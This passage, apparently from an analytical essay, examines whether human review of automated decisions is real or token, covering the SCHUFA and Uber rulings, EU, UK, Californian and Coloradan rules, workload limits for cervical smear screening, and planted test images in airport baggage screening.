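The CJEU held that Article 22 applies when three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the Wiesbaden court had described it as automated in its question. For the effects, the judges relied on that court's factual finding that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". They concluded that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score and somebody else "draws strongly"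 on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

The judges also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made one. She could ask the bank, but a bank generally doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. Companies could then avoid Article 22 by splitting the work, with one producing the score and the other acting on it.

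The judges applied the "solely automated" condition to SCHUFA's calculation, which involved no reviewer, and did not examine whether the bank's staff had reviewed OQ's application properly. They set no minimum review time, did not say what a loan officer must read, and put no percentage on "almost all".

They observe that a loan officer who doesn't know how the agency produced a score can't find a mistake in it, however long she spends on the file. She can weigh the score against other facts, such as the applicant's salary, but her authority over the score itself is only nominal.

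### Whether habitual deference makes every sign-off token

Some readers draw a broader lesson from the case. If a score counts as a decision because the bank nearly always follows it, then perhaps any machine output counts as one when the responsible employee nearly always approves it. On this reading, the pattern of approvals would make the sign-off a token, whatever the employee did in a particular case.

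The point about splitting the work supports this reading. Suppose a bank starts calculating scores itself instead of buying them, and its loan officers defer to them as much as before. Applicants are in the same position, so it would be odd if the score were no longer a decision. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that the city's data protection commissioner drew a similar parallel on the day of the judgment, comparing credit agencies with AI systems that do the preparatory work for a decision.

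An Austrian court has also applied the SCHUFA reasoning within a single organisation. The public employment service, the AMS, planned to sort jobseekers into three groups by an automated estimate of their chances of finding work. The grouping would influence their support, though a counsellor could change the group. The Austrian data protection authority stopped the system in August 2020. A federal court lifted the ban that December because counsellors had the final say and the AMS had instructed and trained them not to adopt the estimate unquestioningly. Two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, Austria's highest administrative court overturned that ruling and sent the case back. The lower court had to examine whether the estimate would in practice decisively guide the counsellors, so instructions and training were not enough on their own.

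But a high rate of agreement isn't enough to tell a careful reviewer from a careless one, as the two housing branches with the same override rate showed. If agreement alone were enough for a review to count as token, the law would treat both reviewers alike, and a bank would gain nothing by paying for the careful one.

The "draws strongly" test works better for the purpose the CJEU gave it. Even when a careful loan officer reads every file, a low score may lead to refusal 98% of the time, and the applicant has good reason to want an explanation from the agency. An organisation could pass this test and fail the one in WP251, or the reverse, because the first measures the score's influence and the second concerns the reviewer's work.

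Verfassungsblog points out that the "draws strongly" test is also difficult for the agency to apply. The same score might count as a decision if one bank uses it as its only criterion, but not if another treats it as one factor among several. Yet the agency must inform people before it processes their data, when it may not know how much weight a bank, employer or insurer will give the score.

Habitual agreement is therefore a reason to demand proof that the review is real. If staff follow the machine in 98% of cases, the organisation should have to show what they opened and what they would have rejected, which it can do if they really review the decisions. This goes further than the CJEU did, but it fits the rule that organisations must be able to demonstrate compliance.

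### What followed in Germany and at the CJEU

The case returned to the Wiesbaden court, which had to examine whether Section 31 of Germany's data protection act was a valid legal basis for scoring, according to A&O Shearman's *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision making*. The court had already expressed serious doubts, because Section 31 regulates how businesses may use a score but not how an agency produces one. Without a valid law, SCHUFA would need OQ's explicit consent or proof that the scoring was necessary for a contract.

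The German government proposed a replacement in February 2024. It would have allowed scoring under stricter conditions and banned the use of certain data, including names, addresses and information from social networks. The bill lapsed when the governing coalition collapsed and an early election ended the parliamentary term.

SCHUFA responded that most of its customers had described the score as important but not usually decisive on its own. This may well be true, but it doesn't show that banks fall outside the CJEU's test, because a bank can draw strongly on a score without relying on it alone. The judgment also means that an agency's legal position improves if its customers report that their staff exercise independent judgement, so it has little reason to check whether they do.

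The CJEU returned to credit scoring in February 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because a credit agency's automated assessment found that she was not creditworthy enough. The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The explanation could, for example, include how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the agency claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

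That judgment makes a real review easier to obtain, although it doesn't set a standard for reviewers either. Someone who learns that an old bill recorded as unpaid lowered her score can prove that she paid it. Whoever handles her objection then has a specific claim to check, much as the housing official would if the applicant pointed to her payslip.

### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had examined human review more directly in April 2023, eight months before the SCHUFA ruling. Uber had permanently blocked drivers in Britain and Portugal from its app after its software detected signs of fraud. The drivers said a machine had dismissed them. Uber replied that a specialist team in Kraków had investigated each case, and that at least two employees had to agree before it blocked a driver. In 2021 a lower court had accepted this as human involvement.

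The appeal judges, however, found that Uber had failed to show that its employees' part in the decisions was much more than "purely symbolic". Uber had not shown that the reviewers had spoken to the drivers, and it had not explained what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had.

The judges put the burden of proof on the company, which had the records, and gave no weight to the number of people who signed. They looked for evidence that reviewers were competent and had contact with the driver, which largely matches WP251, but they set no minimum time per case. A company could meet those points with qualified staff who telephone every driver and then confirm whatever the software suggested. The judgment is good authority for rejecting undocumented review, but less helpful for assessing well-documented, superficial review.

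The drivers used their right under the GDPR to ask what data a company holds about them and how it makes automated decisions. Without that right, people would find it even harder to discover whether anyone had reviewed their case.

### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital rules, on 19 November 2025, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The package included a new version of Article 22, which the Council, which represents the member states' governments, has revised several times.

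| | Current GDPR | Commission, November 2025 | Council drafts, April and May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A right not to be subject to solely automated decisions | Organisations may take such decisions, but only under an exception | The right, as in the current GDPR |
| Exceptions | Contract, law or explicit consent | The same | The same |
| Contract exception when a person could also decide | Article 22 does not mention this | The exception can still apply | The exception can still apply, according to a recital |

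Organisations disagree about when automation is "necessary" for a contract. A strict reader would say that full automation is never necessary, because a bank employee can decide on a loan. WP251 leans towards this reading. It doesn't accept automation as necessary when a less intrusive method would be equally effective, though it allows that human review may be impractical when a company receives huge numbers of applications. Under the Commission's wording, a bank could rely on the exception "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise". Supporters, including business groups, see this as a useful clarification that stops regulators from reading the prohibition too broadly.

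EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that the proposal moved Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The objection to the opening words seems less serious than the objection to the contract exception, because a rule that allows automated decisions "only where" an exception applies still forbids all others. A wider contract exception would let companies automate many more decisions without asking for consent.

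The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft of 20 February, left Article 22 unchanged, which EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed. But a milder version of the change returned in April. The Council's note to governments, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), explains that several of them had asked for a version that preserved the prohibition and the right. The clarification about contracts moved to recital 38, and the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft of 21 May, kept that recital.

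A recital guides judges but is not binding. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticizes the Council's drafts for generally shortening the law and lengthening the recitals, which it says leaves more power with the regulators whose strict readings prompted the reform. The new recital 38 fits that description, although it tells regulators to be less strict.

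None of these versions defines how much human involvement is enough. They would still affect rubber-stamping, because a bank that may lawfully automate its refusals has less reason to pay someone to sign them. Suppose a loan officer has 300 minutes a day for 100 refusals, or three minutes each. If the bank drops the sign-off and five applicants ask for human intervention, she can spend an hour on each. The other 95 get no review, but the three-minute reviews they had before may not have been meaningful. Whether applicants gain depends on how many know they can ask, and Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

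The Omnibus could also make token review harder to expose. The Commission proposed letting organisations refuse requests for access to personal data, or charge for them, when people make them for purposes other than protecting their data. That might include a dismissed driver who wants evidence for a lawsuit. The Council's May draft instead requires the organisation to demonstrate an "abusive intention". A European Trade Union Institute study, reported in Turki's *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (2026), concluded that the Commission's proposal weakens employees' data protection rights.

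The governments had expected to agree on a position in June 2026, but Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus*. They reached agreement on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Final negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has settled its own position, as White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. A draft report from two of its committees would largely keep the existing safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have since proposed more than 1,000 amendments on privacy alone, according to *Ranking*, published in October by the privacy group noyb. The original Article 22 therefore still applies in December 2026, although Britain has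 already replaced its own version.

### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 addresses token review through system design. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI, which includes most systems for scoring people's credit, selecting job applicants and assessing claims for public benefits. Developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Depending on the risk, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

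Article 14 also requires developers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. But the professionals in the European Commission's experiment followed a biased AI despite a warning, so an on-screen warning may satisfy a checklist without helping anyone catch more errors.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A court could reasonably read "support" to include enough time, but the Act sets no explicit time requirement, maximum workload or minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. It therefore doesn't expressly prevent a bank from giving its loan officer 18 seconds per case, even if the system is well designed and has a clear reject button.

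The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Separate confirmation is important because a second reviewer who has seen the first one's answer may simply follow it.

Complying with Article 14 of the AI Act wouldn't settle whether a decision is solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 14 is mainly about what the system allows an overseer to do, while Article 22 depends on what somebody did in a particular case. Complying with one can still help with the other, because a system that logs which documents the overseer opened would help a bank prove that the review was real.

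These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a separate Omnibus on AI. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* describes the deal governments confirmed in May. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced Parliament's approval on 16 June, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's approval on 29 June.

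## British and American rules on proof of real review

Britain kept the GDPR, including Article 22, when it left the EU. On 5 February 2026 it replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, from the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. In the United States, California and Colorado have rules on automated decisions that apply from 1 January 2027, and some states have separate laws on medical refusals. The American rules are more detailed than the European ones about what a reviewer must do, and Colorado's also list the evidence a company can use to prove the reviewer did it.

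### Britain's undefined standard

Under Article 22A, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. European authorities had said much the same in guidelines, but Britain has now put it into law. The article doesn't define "meaningful" and names only one factor that anyone applying the test must consider, which is how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. A bank whose staff nearly always follow a credit score would therefore have to explain what the staff contributed. Article 22D allows a minister to specify kinds of involvement that do or do not count.

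The new articles also make automation easier. A British company used to need a contract, a law or the person's explicit consent before it could automate an important decision. It can now rely on almost any of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, although stricter conditions still apply to sensitive data such as health records. In return, it must tell the person about the decision, let them comment on and contest it, and arrange for a human to intervene if they ask.

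A British company therefore has less reason to pretend that a person decided, but it still has some, because these safeguards don't apply when a person really did. For example, an employer that rejects 5,000 applicants by software might find it easier to have a recruiter click on each name than to offer them all a chance to object.

The ICO published draft guidance on automated decisions in March 2026. In the regulator's example, a hiring manager studies the successful candidate but rejects another with one click. The ICO treats each candidate's outcome as a separate decision, so careful review of the successful candidate doesn't make the rejection a human decision. The employer must be able to show that it complies with the law, as in the EU, but Articles 22A to 22D don't specify what records would be enough.

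### California's three-part test

California's rules apply only to technology that replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a significant decision without "human involvement". *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists three requirements for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

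A recruiter who can overrule a score but never opens the application fails the second part. So does a doctor who sees only billing codes, if the patient's record is relevant. A loan officer who knows that a score of 60 means a one in ten chance of default might meet the first part, which concerns interpreting the score, without knowing that the score is based on a debt the applicant has already paid.

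A company that passes this test is outside the rules altogether. One that fails must give people notice before using the technology. It must also let them opt out in favour of another process or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision, though there are exceptions, including for some hiring tools. The test has no time requirement, according to Zweifel-Keegan's summary. The rules cover only businesses that meet one of three thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million.

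### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed in May 2026, covers technology that "materially influences" decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care, education and public benefits. The technology's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. The law may therefore cover a tool that scores job applicants even if a recruiter reads every application and makes every decision herself.

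It is hard to prove what influenced a recruiter, and the applicant has no access to the evidence. The Colorado attorney general's rules, adopted on 19 November, therefore put the burden of proof on the company. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the main provisions. If a system produces a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output about a person, and the company reviews it "before or during the decision-making process", the state presumes that the output materially influenced the decision.

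The company can rebut the presumption by showing that the person who made the decision independently reviewed substantial information other than the system's output, "had the time reasonably necessary" to do so, and had the authority and expertise for it. It can also point to a decision that went against the output.

One example in the rules is a hiring manager who looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each one's AI score. Because the manager saw the score, Colorado presumes that it influenced the decision. The employer can probably rebut this with evidence of the manager's review, but it can't if the manager simply hires the first name on a ranked list.

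The presumption changed as the rules developed. The August draft offered two alternative standards, and the law blog Byte Back (2026) thought companies would find the second easier to satisfy. An October draft adopted the second and presumed that the output had influenced the decision if a reviewer had seen the output and the decision was "consistent with" it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, that this "conflates correlation with causation". The presumption would apply even when a trained reviewer had reached the same answer independently.

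The adopted wording that Staney quotes doesn't mention whether the reviewer agreed with the machine. If that condition was dropped, the presumption now also applies when the reviewer rejected the machine's answer. That may be reasonable, since a low score can affect even an applicant who gets the job, for instance if it leads the manager to demand an extra interview.

The experimental evidence supports presuming influence. In Rastogi's second experiment, wrong predictions misled people even when they had ample time and facts that the AI lacked. But the same result casts doubt on the rebuttal, because it suggests that meeting Colorado's list is better evidence of effort than of independent judgment. The volunteers also had full authority to disagree, so an employer whose reviewers worked under the same conditions could probably have satisfied most of the list even though the AI had changed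 many of their answers.

Past disagreement with the tool is even weaker evidence of real review, because a recruiter who reads nothing can still override scores at random, like the official in the housing office's south branch. Disagreement is much better evidence if the file shows what the recruiter found that the tool had missed.

A company that fails to rebut the presumption has not necessarily done anything wrong, but it must tell the applicant about the tool's role within 30 days of an adverse decision, supply further information on request within 15 days, and offer a human review. Some companies may prefer this to rebutting the presumption. If an employer rejects 1,000 applicants, spending ten minutes on each to build a rebuttal would take 167 hours. If it instead accepts that the law applies and 3% of the applicants ask for an hour-long review, the reviews would take 30 hours. The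 other 970 would get a notice but no review, and the employer would no longer need to claim that somebody had read their applications.

Staney reported on 3 December that the rules were adopted but not yet final. Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the law, companies have 60 days to correct a violation, and individuals get no new right to sue. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, sued in April 2026 over the law's predecessor. A court order now suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules, so it may be some time before anyone learns how much evidence of real review is enough.

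### Review after a refusal

Colorado's statute sets a more detailed standard for reviews that applicants request. The reviewer must be trained and have the authority to approve, change or override the decision. They must consider "relevant, available primary evidence" and must not "default to the system output". They also need enough information to understand the output's purpose and limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

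Because the standard refers to "primary evidence", the housing official would have to open the applicant's payslip, and reading the software's draft twice would not be enough.

| What the reviewer needs | California, to count as human involvement | Colorado, to rebut the presumption | Colorado, for a review on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Not specified | The time reasonably necessary | No minimum; the company must finish within 45 days |
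| Information | The output and any other relevant information | Substantial information other than the output | Primary evidence, and an explanation of the output |
| Competence | Knows how to interpret and use the output | Expertise in the subject | Training in conducting the review |
| Authority | Can make or change the decision | Can conduct their own review | Can approve, change or override the decision |
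| Independence | Must base the decision on their own analysis | Independent review or analysis | Must not default to the output; AI may not assist |

Staney quotes the adopted rules as saying that AI "may not assist" in the review. This guards against a second machine repeating the first one's mistake, or a reviewer deferring to the first machine again. How much the ban covers depends on what counts as AI. The August version, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, barred automated decision-making technology ("ADMT"), as the statute defines it. That definition excludes tools that people use solely to summarise, organise, translate or present information for human review. If the final rule keeps the term, a reviewer could still use software to translate a letter or summarise a file. But a summary that leaves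 out the payslip could mislead her as much as a recommendation would.

The August draft also asked that, whenever feasible, the reviewer be someone who had not made the original decision and did not work under the person who had. It barred senior managers from steering the reviewer and required the company to protect the reviewer from retaliation. These conditions address the problem Debby Day described at Cigna, where a doctor had the authority to disagree but risked her job by taking the time to do it.

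Other parts of the draft were less convincing. In one example, a shop's software refuses a customer a store card. The reviewer confirms that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the limit, but under the draft she need not examine the underlying evidence. If the score rested on somebody else's unpaid bill, this review would miss the error, although the customer could separately ask for the data to be corrected. The draft also stated that a full reversal "indicates that human review was meaningful". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, objected to the implication that a review was not meaningful if it confirmed the decision. The criticism is fair, since a careful reviewer might confirm a sound decision that a careless one would reverse.

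The right to a review applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Under the August draft, companies were to weigh the harm to the person and whether it could be undone against their size, the cost of the review and the supply of qualified reviewers. The company had to prove that a review was unreasonable. A review was presumed reasonable for a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, such as housing.

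### What business and privacy groups want changed

The Chamber's main practical objection is cost. Crenshaw argued in September that the ban on AI assistance could make reviews "extremely costly and slow" for companies with thousands of refusals, and that small firms may have nobody independent to conduct them. In October the Chamber complained that the state had not published a cost estimate.

The cost depends largely on how many people ask for a review, which nobody knows yet. The two appeal rates for American health insurance, 0.2% and 11.5%, give a rough range. A company with 10,000 refusals a year would have 20 reviews at the lower rate and 1,150 at the higher one. If each review took an hour, even 1,150 would be less work than one full-time job. Complex reviews could take much longer, particularly if they require a software audit, but these figures don't suggest that the duty is unaffordable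 for most large companies.

The objection about timing is stronger. The state adopted its rules 43 days before they were due to apply. AFSA (2026), which represents consumer lenders, said companies could not responsibly set up a review function "in a matter of weeks" and asked for nine to twelve months. SIFMA (2026), the securities industry's association, wanted enforcement to start in January 2028. The suspension in the xAI case may give companies some of that time, but they can't rely on it because they don't know when the judge will rule.

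SIFMA also argued that reviewers should be judged on their competence and authority, not on their separation from the original decision-maker. This would be cheaper, and a colleague from another department may know less about the subject. But a person who reviews her own decision has a reason to confirm it, even if she is well trained. NetChoice, an association of internet companies, warned that requiring too much human involvement could bring back the inconsistency that good automated tools reduce. The differences among Utah's judges show that this concern is real, although a consistent tool can also repeat the same mistake in every case.

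Crenshaw also asked Colorado to confirm that the law doesn't cover tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, such as "if-then" cut-offs, arguing that these involve no discretion. Cigna's PxDx list appears to be such a tool, so the exemption could exclude one of the best-documented cases of hasty approval, even though the law covers insurance claims.

In October, the research and advocacy group EPIC (the Electronic Privacy Information Center), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay called the draft rules a positive step but said that companies could use some of the provisions to evade responsibility. Kara Williams, a lawyer at EPIC, testified that many of the draft rules would let companies "continue to avoid responsibility" for harm.

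This concern has some force because, in practice, a company first decides for itself whether it could rebut the presumption. If it thinks it could, it treats the tool as outside the law and sends no notice after a refusal. The applicant may never learn that a score existed, so she is unlikely to complain, and the attorney general may have no reason to ask for the evidence. Putting the burden of proof on the company helps only once somebody starts an investigation.

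Part of this gap would close if companies had to tell the attorney general each year how many decisions involved a score and in how many they considered the presumption rebutted. The attorney general could then easily identify a company that claimed real review of 200,000 decisions with three reviewers.

### Medical refusals

Two state laws deal directly with refusals like those at Cigna. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids insurers to let software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may make those decisions. That person must consider the treating clinician's recommendation, the patient's individual circumstances and, where applicable, the patient's medical history.

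Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in mid-2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each refusal on medical grounds. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on somebody else's recommendation.

The Arizona and California laws are both more specific than a general duty to involve a human. Approving 50 refusals with one signature is hard to reconcile with Arizona's requirement of individual review. A doctor in California who sees only codes can hardly consider a patient's individual circumstances. Arizona's ban on relying solely on a recommendation also covers the practice that Day called "click and close".

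Neither law sets a minimum time per case or a maximum number of cases per doctor. An insurer could set a handle time of four minutes, as Cigna did, and still instruct its doctors to review every request individually. A regulator would then have to show that four minutes was not enough for the files the doctors received. A fixed minimum would be easier to enforce but hard to choose, because a duplicate request may take 30 seconds and a disputed cancer treatment an hour.

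### What a record of review time can prove

One condition in Colorado's adopted rule is that the person deciding "had the time reasonably necessary" for a review. An employer could meet this condition with a staffing plan that allows enough time, even if its recruiters do not use it. Staffing figures are more useful as evidence against an employer. If a recruiter has six hours for 300 applications, she has 72 seconds for each. If an application takes ten minutes to read, no statement about her diligence can make up for the lack of time.

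The August draft also required companies to keep "review timestamps" for reviews on request. These would show when a review took place and possibly how long the file was open. As with Utah's warrants, a very short time is strong evidence of a poor review, but a long one may only mean that somebody left the file open.

If regulators began to treat long review times as proof of scrutiny, companies would have a reason to produce them. A company could, for example, disable the approve button for the first five minutes of each case. A reviewer with a heavy workload could then open five cases in separate windows, wait five minutes and approve them all. The log would show five minutes for each case, or 25 in total, although only five had passed. An auditor could catch this by comparing the total with the length of the working day, but would have more trouble catching a reviewer who opened one case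 at a time and looked at her phone while she waited.

Rastogi's first experiment comes closest to testing compulsory waiting, because the volunteers could not move on until their time was up. Extra time helped somewhat, but even volunteers given the most time accepted a third of the AI's errors. A legal minimum review time might therefore help reviewers who want to read but are pressed to hurry, since their managers could no longer demand a faster pace. It would help reviewers who trust the machine or don't care much less, and it would delay every easy case.

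Other record-keeping requirements are harder to meet just by waiting. The August draft required a written justification for each review on request, with reasons specific to the evidence and not "a recitation of the ADMT's general logic". In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student at the University of North Texas, asked the state for records of what reviewers considered. A log showing that nobody opened the payslip would settle the housing case. If the log showed that the reviewer had opened it, that would not prove she read it, but a note that the employer pays every four weeks would be good evidence that she had.

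Written reasons can also mislead, because a language model can produce a specific and plausible one in seconds. A company that used one despite the ban on AI assistance could have better-looking files than a company whose reviewers wrote two honest lines.

Crenshaw warned that detailed records would expose companies to future lawsuits. That risk is real, since a rejected applicant who sues for discrimination might obtain the records. It also gives companies a reason to record as little as possible, or to have lawyers draft standard wording for every file. Exempting the records from disclosure would weaken that incentive, but it would also deprive applicants of the evidence they need most.

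None of these laws requires a company to find out how many wrong decisions its reviewers catch. A company with generous review times, qualified staff and complete files could meet every condition in the table and still not know whether its reviewers notice mistakes.

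## Workload limits, planted errors and other remedies

Since 1992, federal rules have limited how fast American laboratories may examine cervical smears. The laboratories must also re-check part of every technician's work. Airports insert images of weapons into luggage scans to see which screeners notice them. Workload limits help reviewers who lack time, and planted errors help those who no longer expect to find anything.

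### The limit on cervical smears

A technician who screens a cervical smear, or Pap test, searches hundreds of thousands of cells for a few that might indicate cancer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Biomed Firms Race to Improve Pap Smear Tests*. A supervisor must confirm any abnormal result, but most negative results are issued based on the technician's judgment alone.

In November 1987 the Wall Street Journal reported on "Pap mills", laboratories where the people screening Pap smears had an incentive to rush. Some laboratories paid technicians by the case or set quotas of over 200 slides a day, according to Paxton's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (2010). California barred laboratories from requiring more than 75 slides a day, but technicians could volunteer for more, and many did because they were paid per slide. The Los Angeles Times' *Pap Smears* quotes an estimate that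 150 technicians around Los Angeles had two jobs and averaged 150 to 250 slides a day.

Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments in 1988, after several women had died of cervical cancer following false negatives from high-volume laboratories. Reason's *A Woman's Worry* (1993) notes that three professional bodies opposed the law. The federal regulation, *Laboratory Requirements*, limits each technician to 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours of work. For shorter days the limit is:

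maximum slides = hours spent examining slides × 100 ÷ 8

Someone who screens for four hours may therefore examine up to 50 slides, an average of 4.8 minutes each. The limit covers a technician's combined work for all employers and applies to volunteers, which closes the gaps in California's old rule. Supervisors must also set a personal limit for each technician, based on measured accuracy, and reassess it at least every six months. The regulation forbids laboratories from using the 100 slides as a performance target.

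Compliance has been uneven. Robert Bredt, a laboratory inspector, told Paxton that 95% to 99% of technicians had the legal maximum as their personal limit. He had never seen a laboratory discover its own breach, because staff counted slides but did not divide them by hours. Ann Moriarty, a pathologist, said that the original limits were "decided upon without any scientific backing". California later set a limit of 80 slides, and the revisions proposed by New York's Wadsworth Center (2026) include a limit of 80 gynaecological slides. The 244 practitioners surveyed in Thompson and Mason's *How Many Slides?* averaged only 55, so the federal limit probably restricts only the busiest.

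### What happens when technicians speed up

Many laboratories now use a machine that selects 22 small areas of each slide. If all of them look normal, the technician can report a negative result. Otherwise the technician must examine the whole slide. Since 2010, federal regulators have counted a slide toward the workload limit as half a slide if the technician views only the selected areas, and as one and a half if the technician then examines the whole slide.

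In *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick et al. (2010) asked three technicians to work at their usual pace for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe for another three weeks, and finally to aim for a pace about 15% higher for two weeks. Colleagues re-examined every slide. The last two rows of the table apply the federal counting rule to the study's averages.

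| | Usual pace | Fastest pace |
|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 88 | 118 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides examined in full | 25% | 20% |
| Slides reported as abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| Missed abnormalities, as a share of abnormal slides | 3.8% | 7.0% |
| Slides per day as regulators count them | 66 | 83 |
| Legal limit for the hours worked | 91 | 84 |

At the fastest pace, which was just within the legal limit, the technicians found fewer abnormalities. They told the researchers they had stopped looking outside the areas the machine selected and had ignored subtle signs that would normally have made them examine a whole slide. Sometimes they could not remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier.

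The study is small, and its phases always ran in the same order, so tiredness after several weeks may have contributed. The rise in misses, from 11 slides to 21, could be chance (p = 0.08). The published counts also disagree slightly, since the three technicians' totals for the last phase give an abnormal rate of 8.6%, not 8.3%. But Elsheikh (2015) reports that a similar study of another machine had the same result. Elsheikh also describes a review of earlier research in which the machine helped technicians find more serious abnormalities at 60 to 103 slides a day, but not at higher speeds.

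The American Society of Cytopathology therefore recommends that laboratories using these machines average no more than 70 slides a day by the federal count. The technicians met that standard at their usual pace but exceeded it at their fastest.

Moriarty believes that workload limits are one of the main reasons smear screening has improved since 1988. That is plausible, but laboratories also changed how they prepare slides and began testing for the virus that causes most cervical cancer, and no comparison group worked without a limit.

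Under a similar limit of 100 cases a day, the Cigna doctor who refused 121,000 claims in two months could have refused about 4,000. But insurance claims vary much more than smears do, so a single limit would be too high for some and too low for others. A limit would also have done little in Utah, where judges had time to read the warrants but often didn't.

### Re-checking negative results

The regulation also requires each laboratory to re-examine at least 10% of the slides its technicians call negative. The selection must include both random cases and cases from patients at higher risk, and the laboratory must finish the check before it reports those results.

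Re-checking a random tenth of a technician's negatives catches few errors directly. Elsheikh and colleagues cite an estimate that a second look finds only 30% of missed abnormalities, so the re-check would find about 3% of the technician's misses.

Re-checking a tenth of negative slides can expose a laboratory with a very high error rate, but it is a weak basis for setting each technician's personal limit. A technician who screens 55 slides a day produces about 6,000 negatives in six months, and colleagues re-check 600 of them. Before the federal law, one Californian laboratory that already re-checked a tenth of its normal slides found that technicians had misread 5% to 6% of them. That rate would mean at least 30 errors among the 600. At the usual pace in Elsheikh's study, colleagues would find about three. They would find about five if the technician missed twice as many, but a difference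 that small could easily be due to chance.

### Planted weapons at airports

The idea of planting errors is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales trace it in *One year later* to a 1964 discussion of people who monitored radar or inspected factory goods.

Threat image projection typically adds a fictional weapon to 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was planted. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it. European Union rules require extra training for screeners who catch too few planted items, and some airports attach rewards or penalties to the scores.

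In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners had seen over four years at a European airport. Screeners' scores on these images predicted how well they did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real weapons or other prohibited items through security.

They also need a lot of data. About 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners and the rest from luck. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an individual, and ideally over 0.9. They use a standard formula to predict reliability when a test becomes k times as long, where r is its present reliability:

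new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

By this formula, reaching a reliability of 0.8 takes about 170 planted images, and reaching 0.9 takes nearly 390. If the housing office planted errors in 3% of an official's 50 daily drafts, the official would see 100 planted errors in 67 working days and 390 in about a year. The office could therefore assess a department within weeks, but it should not discipline an official over one bad month.

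### Whether screeners learn to spot the fakes

Screeners had complained that some planted weapons looked artificial. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) had 83 screeners search images from an airport's own system and compared the results with earlier ratings of how realistic each image was. Weapons that seemed to pass through another object were no easier to find. Screeners found weapons lying at an odd angle to everything around them about 6.5 percentage points more often, but only about one image in six had this flaw. Without the flaw, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

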